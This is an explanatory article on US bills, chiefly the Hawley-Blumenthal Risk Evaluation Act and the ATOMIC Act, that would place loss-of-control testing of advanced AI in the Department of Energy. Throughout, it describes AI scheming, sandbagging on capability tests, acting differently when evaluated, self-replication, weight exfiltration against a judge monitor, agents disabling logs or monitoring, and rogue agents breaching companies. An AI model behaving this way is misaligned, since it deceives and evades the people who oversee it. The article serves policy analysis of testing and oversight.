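# US bills to put loss-of-control testing of advanced AI in national-security agencies

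## What loss-of-control testing is, and which federal bodies could do it

Loss-of-control testing examines whether an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system can escape, deceive or resist the people who oversee it, and whether it tends to do so. In the United States, there is dispute over which federal agency should do any such testing and whether that agency may compel developers to take part.

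In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, hereafter the Risk Evaluation Act). It would set up a compulsory testing program in the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Other members of Congress have since proposed giving Energy a narrower task, giving powers to the Department of Homeland Security, or placing testing in the Department of Commerce, which already tests AI systems with the consent of the companies that build them.

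### Loss of control, scheming and misalignment

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators do not intend or permit and cannot readily stop. For example, a user might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to clear old messages from her inbox. The agent might start deleting mail she needs and continue after she tells it to stop, until she finds a way to cut off its access.

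Researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean something much more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It says experts disagree widely on whether this will ever happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. The paper also describes a scale, proposed by other researchers, that runs from "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to interrupt, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to end. The choice of definition matters for a testing law because a broad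 one would require an agency to look into ordinary malfunctions. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition is broad, covering any deviation from an operator's rules.

An AI system is scheming when it deceives its developers or operators, for example by hiding its capabilities or aims. A worker does something similar when he slows down while the foreman is timing him, so that the quota stays low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which some models scored lower than usual on a test of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

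Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. A common example is a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions because its developers trained it to give answers that users approve of. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, uses this effect to illustrate misalignment. OpenAI's own tests reportedly missed excessive flattery in a version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. This was misalignment without loss of control, because OpenAI was able to withdraw the version and did so.

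Control does not depend on alignment alone. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. Control can also be lost without any system misbehaving. People may hand over so many decisions to AI systems, under competitive pressure or out of trust, that nobody can oversee them any longer. Researchers call this passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers on the subject often tie loss of control closely to misalignment and often leave control itself undefined. A test of a single model is unlikely to detect the passive kind, and the testing in dispute in Congress mainly concerns the active kind, in which a system itself undermines the controls on it.

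### What a test can measure

A loss-of-control test can measure what a system could do, what it tends to do, or whether the safeguards around it would stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published unusually detailed accounts of its methods, which show the differences most clearly.

Tests of the first kind measure capability by giving the model a task and seeing whether it can complete it. Being able to copy itself onto other computers, for example, would help an AI system survive an attempt to shut it down. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks this down into smaller tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of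 the time. These were simplified versions of the real tasks, and the models did worse at the later steps of copying themselves than at the early ones. The figures are also more than a year old.

Measuring propensity, or what a system tends to do, requires a different test design, because a model that misbehaves when instructed to has shown only that it can. The institute's researchers confirmed that models can subtly "sandbag" (deliberately underperform in a test) when induced to. They then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past test runs for models sandbagging without being induced, and found none that reasoned openly about intending to underperform. In a few cases, though, models detected that they were being evaluated and acted differently, which complicates any attempt to measure propensity.

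Whether safeguards would hold depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings. In an example from the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, a model carries out a legitimate task while trying to smuggle out a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system, and a second model acts as a judge that tries to catch it. The result depends on how good the judge is. In real use, it would also depend on the system's permissions, the networks and accounts it can reach, and the importance of the machinery it interacts with. An agency could run many capability tests with access to the model alone, but to find out whether a developer's safeguards work, it would also have to know how the developer monitors and restricts the system, which the company may be reluctant to disclose.

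All of these tests differ from misuse tests, in which testers pose as criminals or terrorists and try to extract dangerous help from a model. In its trends report, the institute says it found "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's refusals across a wide range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. Finding such a jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The model's own aims hardly matter in misuse tests, because the danger comes from the human user. A developer guards against misuse by training the model to refuse malicious requests, and against a model that might itself be untrustworthy by monitoring and restricting it.

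Misuse and loss of control overlap. Uuk and colleagues observe that persuasion and self-copying are relevant to both. So is hacking, which could help a criminal or a runaway agent. A person could also deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control. An agency that tests for misuse therefore already does some of the capability testing needed for loss of control, but it does not learn from this what a system would do unprompted.

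In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Tests of hacking ability can indicate how much damage such agents could do, but not whether an agent would start an attack that nobody had asked for. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the framework also covers that, because the White House still had not released the text in September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

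### The candidate agencies

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the stockpile. They have staff with security clearances, computers for classified work and long experience of secret technical projects. Most of the other laboratories do different work, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, which run large scientific facilities and supercomputers that university researchers use for work they publish. The department also funds research on energy supply and efficiency.

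The Department of Energy is therefore quite different from an intelligence service, as it combines open science, energy policy and nuclear weapons. A testing program at a weapons laboratory would inherit that laboratory's secrecy, while one at a science laboratory could have more contact with outside researchers. The Risk Evaluation Act calls for classified testing "within the Department of Energy" but doesn't name NNSA or any laboratory, so the Secretary of Energy would decide where to put it.

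The candidate in the Department of Commerce is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It has the most direct experience of testing commercial AI models of all the candidates. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so all five of the largest US developers then had agreements. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has also worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to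 evaluate systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) noted in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Companies took part voluntarily, however, and the center had no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The Department of Homeland Security deals with threats inside the country. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps operators of power grids, pipelines and computer networks defend them and recover from attacks. This experience is more relevant to handling an AI system that has already caused trouble than to examining one before release, which helps explain why one later bill would give the department powers to shut systems down.

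The intelligence agencies collect and analyze information, mainly about foreign governments and groups. The most relevant is the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The NSA has deep technical expertise and can keep secrets. But these agencies publish little about their work, and the law restricts what they may do inside the United States, where the AI companies in question are based.

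These bodies already work together. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had members from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI convenes the group, and CAISI's agreements from that month allow testing in classified settings. Putting one agency in charge would thus leave room for the others' expertise. It would settle who leads, who sees the results and who answers to Congress for them.

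### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, help develop voluntary standards, and conduct unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

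The statement refers to security throughout but uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", areas where the usual worry is a human attacker. The statement does not mention loss of control, scheming or misalignment. The closest instruction is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which applies to the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The text does not forbid CAISI to test American systems for loss of control, and the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, but the mandate did not call for such tests.

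Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's view has held up fairly well for day-to-day testing, since the center kept evaluating models before release. But the new mission statement left out loss of control, so Carvao's view is more informative on that subject. Because the center had no statute, a cabinet secretary was able to redefine its purpose simply by announcing the change.

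The lack of a statute also limits CAISI's power to compel testing, because a federal agency has only the powers that the law gives it. CAISI's agreements last only as long as both sides want them. In May 2026, reports circulated that the administration was considering an executive order to require review of models before release, but the framework it completed in August was voluntary. A lasting duty on developers would most likely need an act of Congress.

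### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

Any senator or representative can introduce a bill, so introduction alone is little evidence of support. The chamber refers the bill to a committee according to its subject. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, although it concerns the Department of Energy. The chair decides whether the committee takes up a bill, and most bills go no further. If the committee acts, its members may amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

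In the Senate, a contested bill then needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate and a simple majority to pass. Neither party has held 60 seats in the present Congress, so a disputed AI bill needs support from both. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents that. The House has no 60-vote rule. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president may then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

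Members of Congress often attach measures to must-pass bills, which Congress passes every year. This is a shortcut because an attached measure needs no separate vote on final passage. The best-known must-pass bill is the defense authorization act. It sets policy for the armed forces and for NNSA's weapons programs, so a testing program at Energy would fit there more naturally than one at Commerce. Even if one chamber's version includes a measure, negotiators from the two chambers can drop it late in the process, when they settle on a common text. A new program that becomes law usually still needs money, which Congress grants in separate spending bills.

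The current Congress, the 119th, began on January 3, 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start again from committee referral.

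## What the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require

The Risk Evaluation Act is short. One section of the official U.S. Senate text puts duties on developers, another sets up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (the Evaluation Program) in the Department of Energy, and most of the rest is definitions. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

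The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test data for later decisions about federal oversight. Developers of the largest systems would have to take part in the program and give the Department of Energy the materials it needs, and they could not release a system unless they complied. The bill does not set a safety standard that systems must meet, although several press accounts suggested it did. Such a standard would greatly affect how much power the department has.

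### Which systems and developers the bill covers

The duties apply to developers of any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Computing done each time somebody uses the system would not count toward the threshold, even though developers can improve a system's answers by letting it compute for longer then.

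The bill has no rules for counting training computation when a developer builds one system from another. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the small model could be very capable and still fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, unless the Department of Energy added the large model's training to the total. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that better training methods can also raise a system's abilities without a matching rise in computation, so some high-risk systems may never reach the threshold.

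The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The resolution must go through the same steps as a bill, with no fast track. This prevents a secretary from exempting most developers, or extending the bill to much smaller systems, without a vote. Biometric Update presents the mechanism as a way to keep the threshold up to date, which seems optimistic because Congress can already change the number by ordinary legislation and the new procedure is hardly easier.

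A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition covers more than the handful of companies that train the largest models. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and retrains it heavily for medical work. If the original training took more than 10^26 operations, the startup would probably be a covered developer too, even though somebody else paid for nearly all the computing. The bill has no exemption for small companies.

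### What counts as a loss-of-control scenario

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven kinds of behavior. For each one, the table gives an invented minor example that seems to fit the bill's wording.

| What the system does | A minor case that would fit |
|---|---|
| (A) Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot answers in English after its operator told it to use French |
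| (B) Deviates from rules that its designers or operators set | A store's assistant offers a refund that store policy forbids |
| (C) Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | A coding agent edits a settings file to give itself access to another folder |
| (D) Operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended | A cooking assistant gives tax advice |
| (E) Pursues goals other than the intended ones | A game-playing system circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
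| (F) Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent switches off a log that was slowing it down |
| (G) Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity | None, because this part requires harm to humanity |

Any one of the seven is enough, and only (G) mentions harm. Under the literal wording, an ordinary software bug therefore seems to qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, even if the operator notices and fixes it right away. A program with a bug does what its code tells it to do, so it may not behave "contrary to its programming", but it can easily break an operator's rule or do something outside its intended scope.

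The bill makes harm a condition only in part (G), which weighs against reading that condition into the six parts before it. An agent that disables its own shutdown switch is also exactly what the bill is about, even if it has not yet caused harm. A lawyer could still argue for the narrower reading, because (G) begins with "otherwise", which may imply that the earlier parts also concern harmful behavior, and courts sometimes interpret items in a list in light of the others.

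The bill does not penalize a developer whose system loses control or require the developer to report it, which limits the importance of how loss of control is defined. The definition still matters because it is part of a broader term, "adverse AI incident", and the Evaluation Program must collect data on how likely such incidents are for each system. If every broken rule counts, the likelihood is close to 100% for any system in wide use, and that figure would be useless to Congress. To learn anything, the Department of Energy would have to grade incidents by severity, which the bill allows but doesn't require.

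The bill's wording also does not clearly separate loss of control from misuse. When a criminal gets a model to explain how to make a poison, the model breaks its developer's rules, so the case fits (B) even though a person is directing the model throughout. The bill lists weaponization by an adversary as a separate kind of adverse incident, and the same event could count as both. To learn what a system does unprompted, a testing program would have to record misuse separately from loss of control.

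The definition is broad, but it largely does not cover passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions to AI systems. Each system may be following its instructions perfectly, in which case (A) to (F) do not apply. The bill's other adverse incidents come a little closer to covering it, since they include threats to critical infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". But it is hard to see how testers could measure the erosion of a labor market by examining one model.

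### Scheming and superintelligence

The bill defines scheming behavior as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding "true capabilities and objectives" and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. Because these are only examples, a system that hides its capabilities but has no secret objectives would most likely also count.

It is less clear whether scheming requires intent, because the bill never uses that word. But "to deceive", "hiding" and "attempting" all describe conduct with an aim, so a false statement alone is probably not enough. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has tested a program when it has not. It may simply have produced the sentence that usually follows finished code, which would be an error. If it makes the false claim only when it has reason to think nobody will check, the claim appears to serve a purpose, and "scheming" becomes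 a reasonable description.

The Department of Energy could distinguish scheming from confident mistakes without deciding whether an AI system has a mind. Testers could set the same task under two conditions, one of which gives the system a reason to conceal something, and compare the results. The experiments in which models scored lower when told that high scores would trigger restrictions roughly followed this pattern. Counting anything that misleads an operator, whatever the cause, would be simpler, but it would classify every confident mistake as scheming.

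The definition also leaves unclear who has to be deceived. A system that fools government testers meets it only if the testers are "operators", which the bill does not define. They probably are, since they would be running the system at the time. But if the developer trained the system to underperform in government tests, the system would be doing what its designers wanted. It would be sensible to treat this as the company's failure to take part honestly, but the bill does not say so.

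The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has three traits or could easily be modified to have them. The system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings and in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". This threshold is lower than the term suggests. Writers on AI usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best human experts, but under the bill a system need only match people in most domains, and its potential for self-modification need only pose a plausible danger. Some of the program's most far-reaching tasks depend on this definition.

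### What developers would hand over

Each covered developer must take part in the program and must give the Secretary, on request, whatever is necessary to carry it out. The bill lists what this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data the developer used to train it
- the model weights
- the "interface engine" or other implementation, roughly the software through which people use the model
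- detailed information about its training, architecture and other aspects

The weights are the most sensitive item. With a copy, the Department of Energy could run the system on its own computers, retrain it to remove its refusals, and study its internal workings for signs that it is concealing something. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same, and the bill sets no rules for how the department must protect them. Testers could use the training data to check whether it included their test questions, in which case a high score would mean little.

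Energy would also need to know about the safeguards around a system, such as the company's monitoring or the permissions it gives its agents, but the list does not mention them. Since the list only gives examples, the Secretary could still ask for these details as "necessary" information, though a company might dispute this.

A developer in the program would have to give the Energy Department documents only if the department requested them. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes a program in which developers submit product information before deploying, and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* specifies that they would provide it if the agency asked. The bill does not explain what "participate" means beyond answering requests, how quickly a developer must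 answer, or where it can object to a request it considers excessive. The department would have to settle these questions in practice, and companies that disagreed would presumably go to court.

Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical-facility security, raised a different concern in *Review* (Coyle, 2025). He wrote that nothing in the bill would limit the Department of Energy from sharing the information, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, which weakens his point about public requests. His concern applies more strongly to sharing within the government, because the bill does not say which other agencies could see a company's weights or how they could use them.

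### What the Evaluation Program would do

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to establish the program. Three of its eight activities concern testing. The program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to collect data on adverse incidents. It would use red teams, groups of testers who attack a system as an enemy would, and their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, as well as blind evaluations.

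Of these, only the general data collection clearly includes loss of control. The bill describes jailbreak testing in some detail, but a jailbreak test mostly measures resistance to human misuse. The bill has no comparable instructions for testing whether a system schemes, escapes or resists shutdown. Department of Energy scientists could choose their own methods, which may be wise given how quickly the field changes, but a program could then satisfy the bill while doing little on loss of control, the subject that makes the bill unusual.

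The Department of Energy would give each participating company a formal report on the risks it found. The program would also recommend containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks, and use its data to inform standards and regulatory options.

The last two activities concern superintelligence. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the program would propose options for managing or preventing it, "including potential nationalization", which would mean government ownership of AI companies or their systems. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) called this requirement ominous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could be catastrophic, welcomed it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal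 AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a sign that the sponsors took the danger seriously. The Department of Energy would write the proposal, but the bill gives it no power to take over anything, so carrying out the proposal would require authority from elsewhere, most likely a new law.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the program's results. The plan would cover trends in self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisionmaking and the automation of AI development. The Secretary would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline proposals for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether a new agency or more funding was needed. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have nine months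 to hire testers, obtain systems, test them and write the plan. The first plan would probably be based on little evidence. The Secretary would have to update it every year, and later versions could be considerably better.

The bill neither appropriates nor authorizes money for the program, as Coyle also noted, so the Department of Energy would have to find the funding itself. Because the text doesn't name NNSA or the national laboratories, a secretary who cared little about the program could meet the deadline with a small headquarters office staffed from existing budgets.

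The public might learn little from the program. Blumenthal promised that it would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", but the bill requires no public reports. The testing is classified, the test reports go to the companies and the plan goes to Congress. The bill also requires no incident reporting after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release should be paired with such reporting, and Biometric Update observes that the annual updates to Congress only partly fill this gap.

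The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The developers' duties have no end date of their own, but once the program ended, developers would have nothing to participate in. A similar problem arises in the first 90 days, when the duties could be in force before the program exists. On a strict reading, nobody could release a large system during that time, because nobody could yet "participate". The bill does not explicitly resolve this, but a court might well avoid such a result by holding that the duty starts when the program does.

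### Taking part without passing

The Act bans anyone from deploying an advanced AI system commercially unless they are "in compliance with subsection (a)". That subsection requires developers to participate in the evaluation program and supply materials, but it does not set a standard that systems must meet in testing.

A developer could therefore cooperate fully, receive a report that its system hides its abilities and tries to disable monitoring, and release the system the next day, because the Energy Department's containment protocols are only recommendations. The developer could also release the system before receiving the report, since the ban does not depend on whether the department has finished or even started testing. MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit systems for testing "prior to deployment". They would have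 to do so if the department asked, but the results could come after deployment.

The bill sets no safety criteria for approval and has no official who issues a clearance, but many accounts described it as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) referred to "required safety criteria" and "government clearance". Reason wrote of testing and approval before deployment, and Biometric Update of "pre-market approvals". The sponsors' own description was closer to the text. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), which drew on a memo about the bill, reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Readers understandably took "requirements" to mean safety requirements for the product.

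Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, went furthest, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. The legal text does not create a veto, but his description has some merit as a prediction. The Energy Department would decide which materials it needed and, at first, what taking part involved. A hostile secretary could make repeated demands and say each time that the company had not yet complied. The company could release anyway, but it would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day if a court later sided with the department. Some companies would wait, and for them the effect would be much like a veto.

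Coyle therefore considers the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, and expects it to become an active one because nothing in it forbids the Energy Department from regulating. But an agency can regulate only if a law gives it that power, not just because the bill doesn't forbid it. Still, the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements within a year, so its sponsors clearly had in mind that a real approval requirement might follow. Congress would have to vote on that requirement separately.

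In September 2026, Senate negotiators were debating a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. That would be a power to stop a release because of the model's characteristics, whereas the Risk Evaluation Act lets the government penalize a release only for what the developer has failed to do.

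### Systems that stay inside the company

In the bill, "deploy" means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including by publishing it as open source. A company that uses a new model only internally has not deployed it, so the ban does not apply, even if the model writes much of the company's software or runs its experiments.

This gap is serious for loss of control because a system can cause harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked Senate leaders in a letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

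In addition to the ban, the bill requires covered developers to take part in the evaluation program whether or not they deploy anything, and its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". MIRI criticizes the bill for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. This is correct if it means automatic disclosure. But the Secretary could apparently request information about an internal system, and a company that refused would owe the daily fine even if it never released the system. The Secretary could not stop the company from using the system internally.

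The bill doesn't make clear how early this power begins. It defines an "advanced" system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue from the past tense that no such system exists until training has passed that point. But the phrase about initiating a training run suggests an earlier start, because it would have little purpose if the duty began only afterwards. The Department of Energy would have good reason to insist on the earlier date, but it would first have to know that a company was planning a run, and the bill doesn't require anyone to announce one.

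The meaning of "custody" is also unclear. When people use a chatbot over the internet, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so a company might claim that the system never left its custody. That claim is weak, because the definition includes providing access, and a bill that missed nearly all commercial use of AI would make no sense. The question is harder when a company invites an outside expert to test an unreleased model. The expert has access and does not work for the developer, which looks like deployment. The company could answer that the ban covers only deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and that a safety test is not commercial use. If that argument failed, companies might do less outside testing before they joined the program.

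### A worked example

Suppose the bill is law, the program is running, and a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. If its chips together perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second, training takes 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 174 days, and the model passes the 10^26 threshold on day 58.

Under the broader reading, the company must take part before day 0, because it is already taking steps to initiate the run. Under the narrower reading, its duty starts on day 58. Joining early is sensible, because if the company wrongly relied on the narrower reading, 58 days of violation would cost it at least $58 million.

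After training ends on day 174, several hundred employees begin using the model, which the bill permits. On day 190 the Department of Energy requests the weights and training data, and the company supplies them. The department's testers find that the model performs worse when it expects restrictions and has twice tried to switch off its monitoring. The company receives their report on day 230 and releases the model unchanged on day 235, without breaking the law or owing a fine.

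If Energy makes its request on day 235 and the company instead refuses to hand over the weights and releases the model that same day, it violates both the duty to supply materials and the ban on deployment. After 30 days it owes at least $30 million. The bill sets no maximum and leaves open whether the two violations carry separate fines, which would raise the minimum to $60 million. It also doesn't specify who would impose the fine or by what procedure. Once the company hands over the weights, the violation ends and it may go on selling the model.

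For a leading developer, $30 million is a small sum. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for July to September 2026 at $10 billion, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic's at about $17 billion. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so their figures may not be comparable. They average roughly $109 million a day for OpenAI and $185 million for Anthropic. The minimum daily fine would be about 0.9% of OpenAI's daily revenue and 0.5% of Anthropic's, and OpenAI would earn $30 million in less than seven hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a later figure equivalent to about $137 million a day, which would make the fine a slightly smaller share of OpenAI's revenue.

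PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported operating losses for the same quarter of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic, or about $118 million and $6 million a day. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would increase OpenAI's loss by less than 1% and Anthropic's by about 16%. Biometric Update judged the penalty high enough to deter companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. The minimum looks too low for that, at least for OpenAI, although a company would also have to consider how its investors and government customers would react to an open breach of federal law.

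The same minimum fine would be a much greater burden on the startup that retrained an open-weight model for medical work. If the startup had $20 million in annual revenue, 20 days of fines would equal its revenue for the year.

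## Other bills that give Energy or Homeland Security a role

Other members of Congress have since reused the Risk Evaluation Act's testing program. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied it into a much larger package, and two House members proposed a version limited to nuclear risks. A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI systems, but it doesn't include testing. In November 2026, three House members outlined a general AI safety bill that also includes an emergency power.

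### Senator Blackburn's draft package

Blackburn's 2026 draft, whose name forms the acronym "TRUMP AMERICA AI", has 17 titles. Most of it deals with other subjects, such as children's safety online, copyright, job losses and the costs of data centers.

Title VI copies the Risk Evaluation Act's scheme almost unchanged. It would create the same Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, with the same computation threshold, definition of loss of control, deployment ban, minimum fine and seven-year limit. Like the original, it sets no standard that a system must meet.

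Another part of the package, Title VII, could make a bad test result evidence in a lawsuit. It would let people sue a developer for harm that its AI system caused, including for failing to warn them. They would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk when the product left its control, or reasonably should have foreseen it. Under Title VI, the Energy Department would already have sent the developer a formal report on the risks it found. A company that received a report of scheming and released the system without a warning would have trouble claiming ignorance.

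The Risk Evaluation Act on its own creates no such financial incentive to act on a bad result. The strength of such an incentive would depend on whether an injured person could obtain the report. Because the testing is classified, a court might never see the report.

The draft also has a section on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, in a subtitle on voluntary standards and evaluation tools, so Blackburn's package appears to keep voluntary work at Commerce alongside compulsory testing at Energy.

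### The ATOMIC Act

On July 27, 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California) introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965). It directs NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. The bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

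The national laboratories would test whether a system gives out sensitive nuclear information, bypasses its safety guardrails, behaves deceptively or acts unpredictably in high-stakes settings, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Deception and unpredictable behavior sound like a general interest in loss of control, but the bill's central term, "AI nuclear incident", is narrower. Deseret News (2026) listed what it includes:

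- producing information or help likely to serve someone who unlawfully develops, acquires or uses a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- producing restricted data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and their materials
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- access to, or interference with, "such a system" by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
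- scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

In this list, "loss of control" means loss of control of nuclear weapons or facilities. An AI system could cause this, and so could a thief using an AI system as a tool. If an AI system copied itself out of its developer's data center and hid, that would not count as an AI nuclear incident unless something nuclear was involved.

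The item on scheming is the only one that clearly concerns an AI system's own conduct, and it has the same limit. It would cover a model that hides knowledge of uranium enrichment from testers, but not one that hides its hacking ability. Testers who caught a model hiding nuclear knowledge would probably learn something about its behavior in other tests, since a tendency to score low on purpose is unlikely to be limited to one subject. But the program's stated task would give them little reason to investigate that broader behavior.

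According to the sponsors' release, the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify by using an enormous amount of computation, which could bring in a company that builds a very large model cheaply. The startup in the earlier example, which retrained somebody else's open-weight model for medical work, would be exempt under the investment test but might not be under a computation test.

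Deseret News also reported that the bill defines advanced AI as using more than 10^26 operations "per second", presumably a mistake for 10^26 operations in total. The computers in the worked example above performed 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A threshold of 10^26 a second would be five million times as high, and no developer could reach it.

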